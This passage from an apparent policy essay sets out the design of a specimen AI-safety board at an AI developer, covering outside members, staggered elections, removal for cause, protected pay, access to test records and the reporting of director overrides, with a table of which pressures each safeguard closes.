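| Seven employees | 3% | 20% |
| Four employees, three outsiders | 59% | 20% |
| Three employees, four outsiders | 100% | 100% |

With three outsiders, the board blocks the release if at least one of the four employees joins them. There is a 59 percent chance of this when the employees decide independently. If the employees have all heard the same arguments and always agree, the three outsiders cannot change the outcome. With a fourth outsider, the outsiders no longer need an employee to join them.

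The calculation assumes that outsiders think differently from staff. Staff could elect four former colleagues who now work elsewhere, and the advantage would disappear. A rule that outside members must not have worked for the developer in the past five years would help, though it would exclude people such as Christiano for a while. It would not exclude outsiders who had reached the same conclusions as staff after reading the same blogs for ten years.

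All members serve a single six-year term. The staff elect the three employees in one year and the four outsiders three years later, much as France elects its Senate in halves. This stops a burst of hiring from changing the whole board at once, but it also makes it harder for minorities to win a seat. If all seven seats were filled together by proportional voting, a group of just over an eighth of the voters could be sure of electing someone. With split elections, it takes just over a quarter of the voters when three seats are open and just over a fifth when four are.

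Only an outside arbitrator can remove a member, and only for causes listed in advance, such as taking a bribe or deliberately leaking secrets. The arbitrator must also approve any dismissal of an employee member from their ordinary job, during the term and for two years after it. Companies already have policies that sound similar, such as the one OpenAI (2026) published in January, which protects employees' rights to raise concerns, including about AI safety. But when the company decides whether it fired someone for raising a concern, outsiders cannot settle the dispute, as the dismissals in October showed.

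A developer would still need to act quickly if a member seemed to be passing secrets to a rival. It could suspend that member's access but continue their full pay while the arbitrator decided, with the runner-up from the last election filling the seat. Without a substitute, a suspension three days before a vote could reduce the votes for delay from four to three.

A guaranteed salary isn't enough to protect overseers' independence. Pay decisions could disadvantage Boeing's certifiers even after the company had reorganised their management. On the specimen board, an employee member's salary rises with the average for colleagues at the same grade, and managers can't award members bonuses or extra shares. Members also have to give up their shares in the developer, and Anthropic's trustees likewise hold no shares in Anthropic.

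That last rule would be expensive for some people. An engineer who exchanged $2 million in shares for cash on joining the board would miss a gain of $2 million if the price then doubled. Many of the best-informed candidates would refuse to stand. The developer could offset some of the loss by paying board members more, as long as it fixed the amount before the election. The voters would keep their own shares, so they might still prefer candidates who seemed unlikely to delay a profitable launch.

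The board can read test results, incident reports and monitoring records without asking permission, and it can open a review itself. Any employee may speak to a member in private. These terms are deliberately broader than Apollo's at OpenAI. They would have let a board see the warning of 27 June 2026 before the evaluations resumed, if someone on it had been looking. The board therefore needs two or three full-time staff of its own, whom the developer pays but cannot hire or fire.

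If the safety board blocks a release, the directors can override it by a two-thirds vote. Before the release, they must send their reasons and the board's objections to an outside authority, following the British rule on rejected advice. The developer may black out confidential details in the public version of these documents, but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the board can say how much is missing.

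| Safeguard | Channel it closes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | Part of screening, by protecting voters from pressure | Management still hires the voters |
| Outside members | Part of shared outlook | Staff may elect outsiders who think as they do |
| Single fixed term | Hope of reappointment | Hope of a promotion or contract afterwards |
| Removal only for cause | Threat of removal from the board | Real breaches that a company looks for selectively |
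| Protected pay and jobs | Threat of dismissal, and rewards during the term | Jobs at other AI developers |
| Direct access to information | None of the four | Problems nobody recorded |
| Reports of overrides | None of the four | An authority that does nothing with them |

The last two safeguards matter because even an independent board can fail if the company withholds information from it or quietly ignores it. They do not make members more willing to say no to the company.

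Some of these rules have better evidence than others. The studies of auditors in Italy and Gujarat support taking the choice of overseer away from the supervised body, but neither tested a secret ballot or a duty to report overrides. The removal rule has some historical support, since Cox was fired and Jaworski wasn't, but that is a sample of only two special prosecutors.

Screening during hiring is the hardest form of influence to prevent. Requiring employees to work at the company for a year before they can vote would stop a last-minute change in the electorate, but it wouldn't address a founder who has spent ten years hiring people who share the founder's appetite for risk. Outside members picked by someone other than the staff would help more, though each such seat would reduce the share of the board that staff choose.

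All these protections also depend on who can change the rules. The specimen board's rules would need to be in a contract or the company's charter, and any change would need the outside authority's consent, as it does for a British nuclear safety committee.
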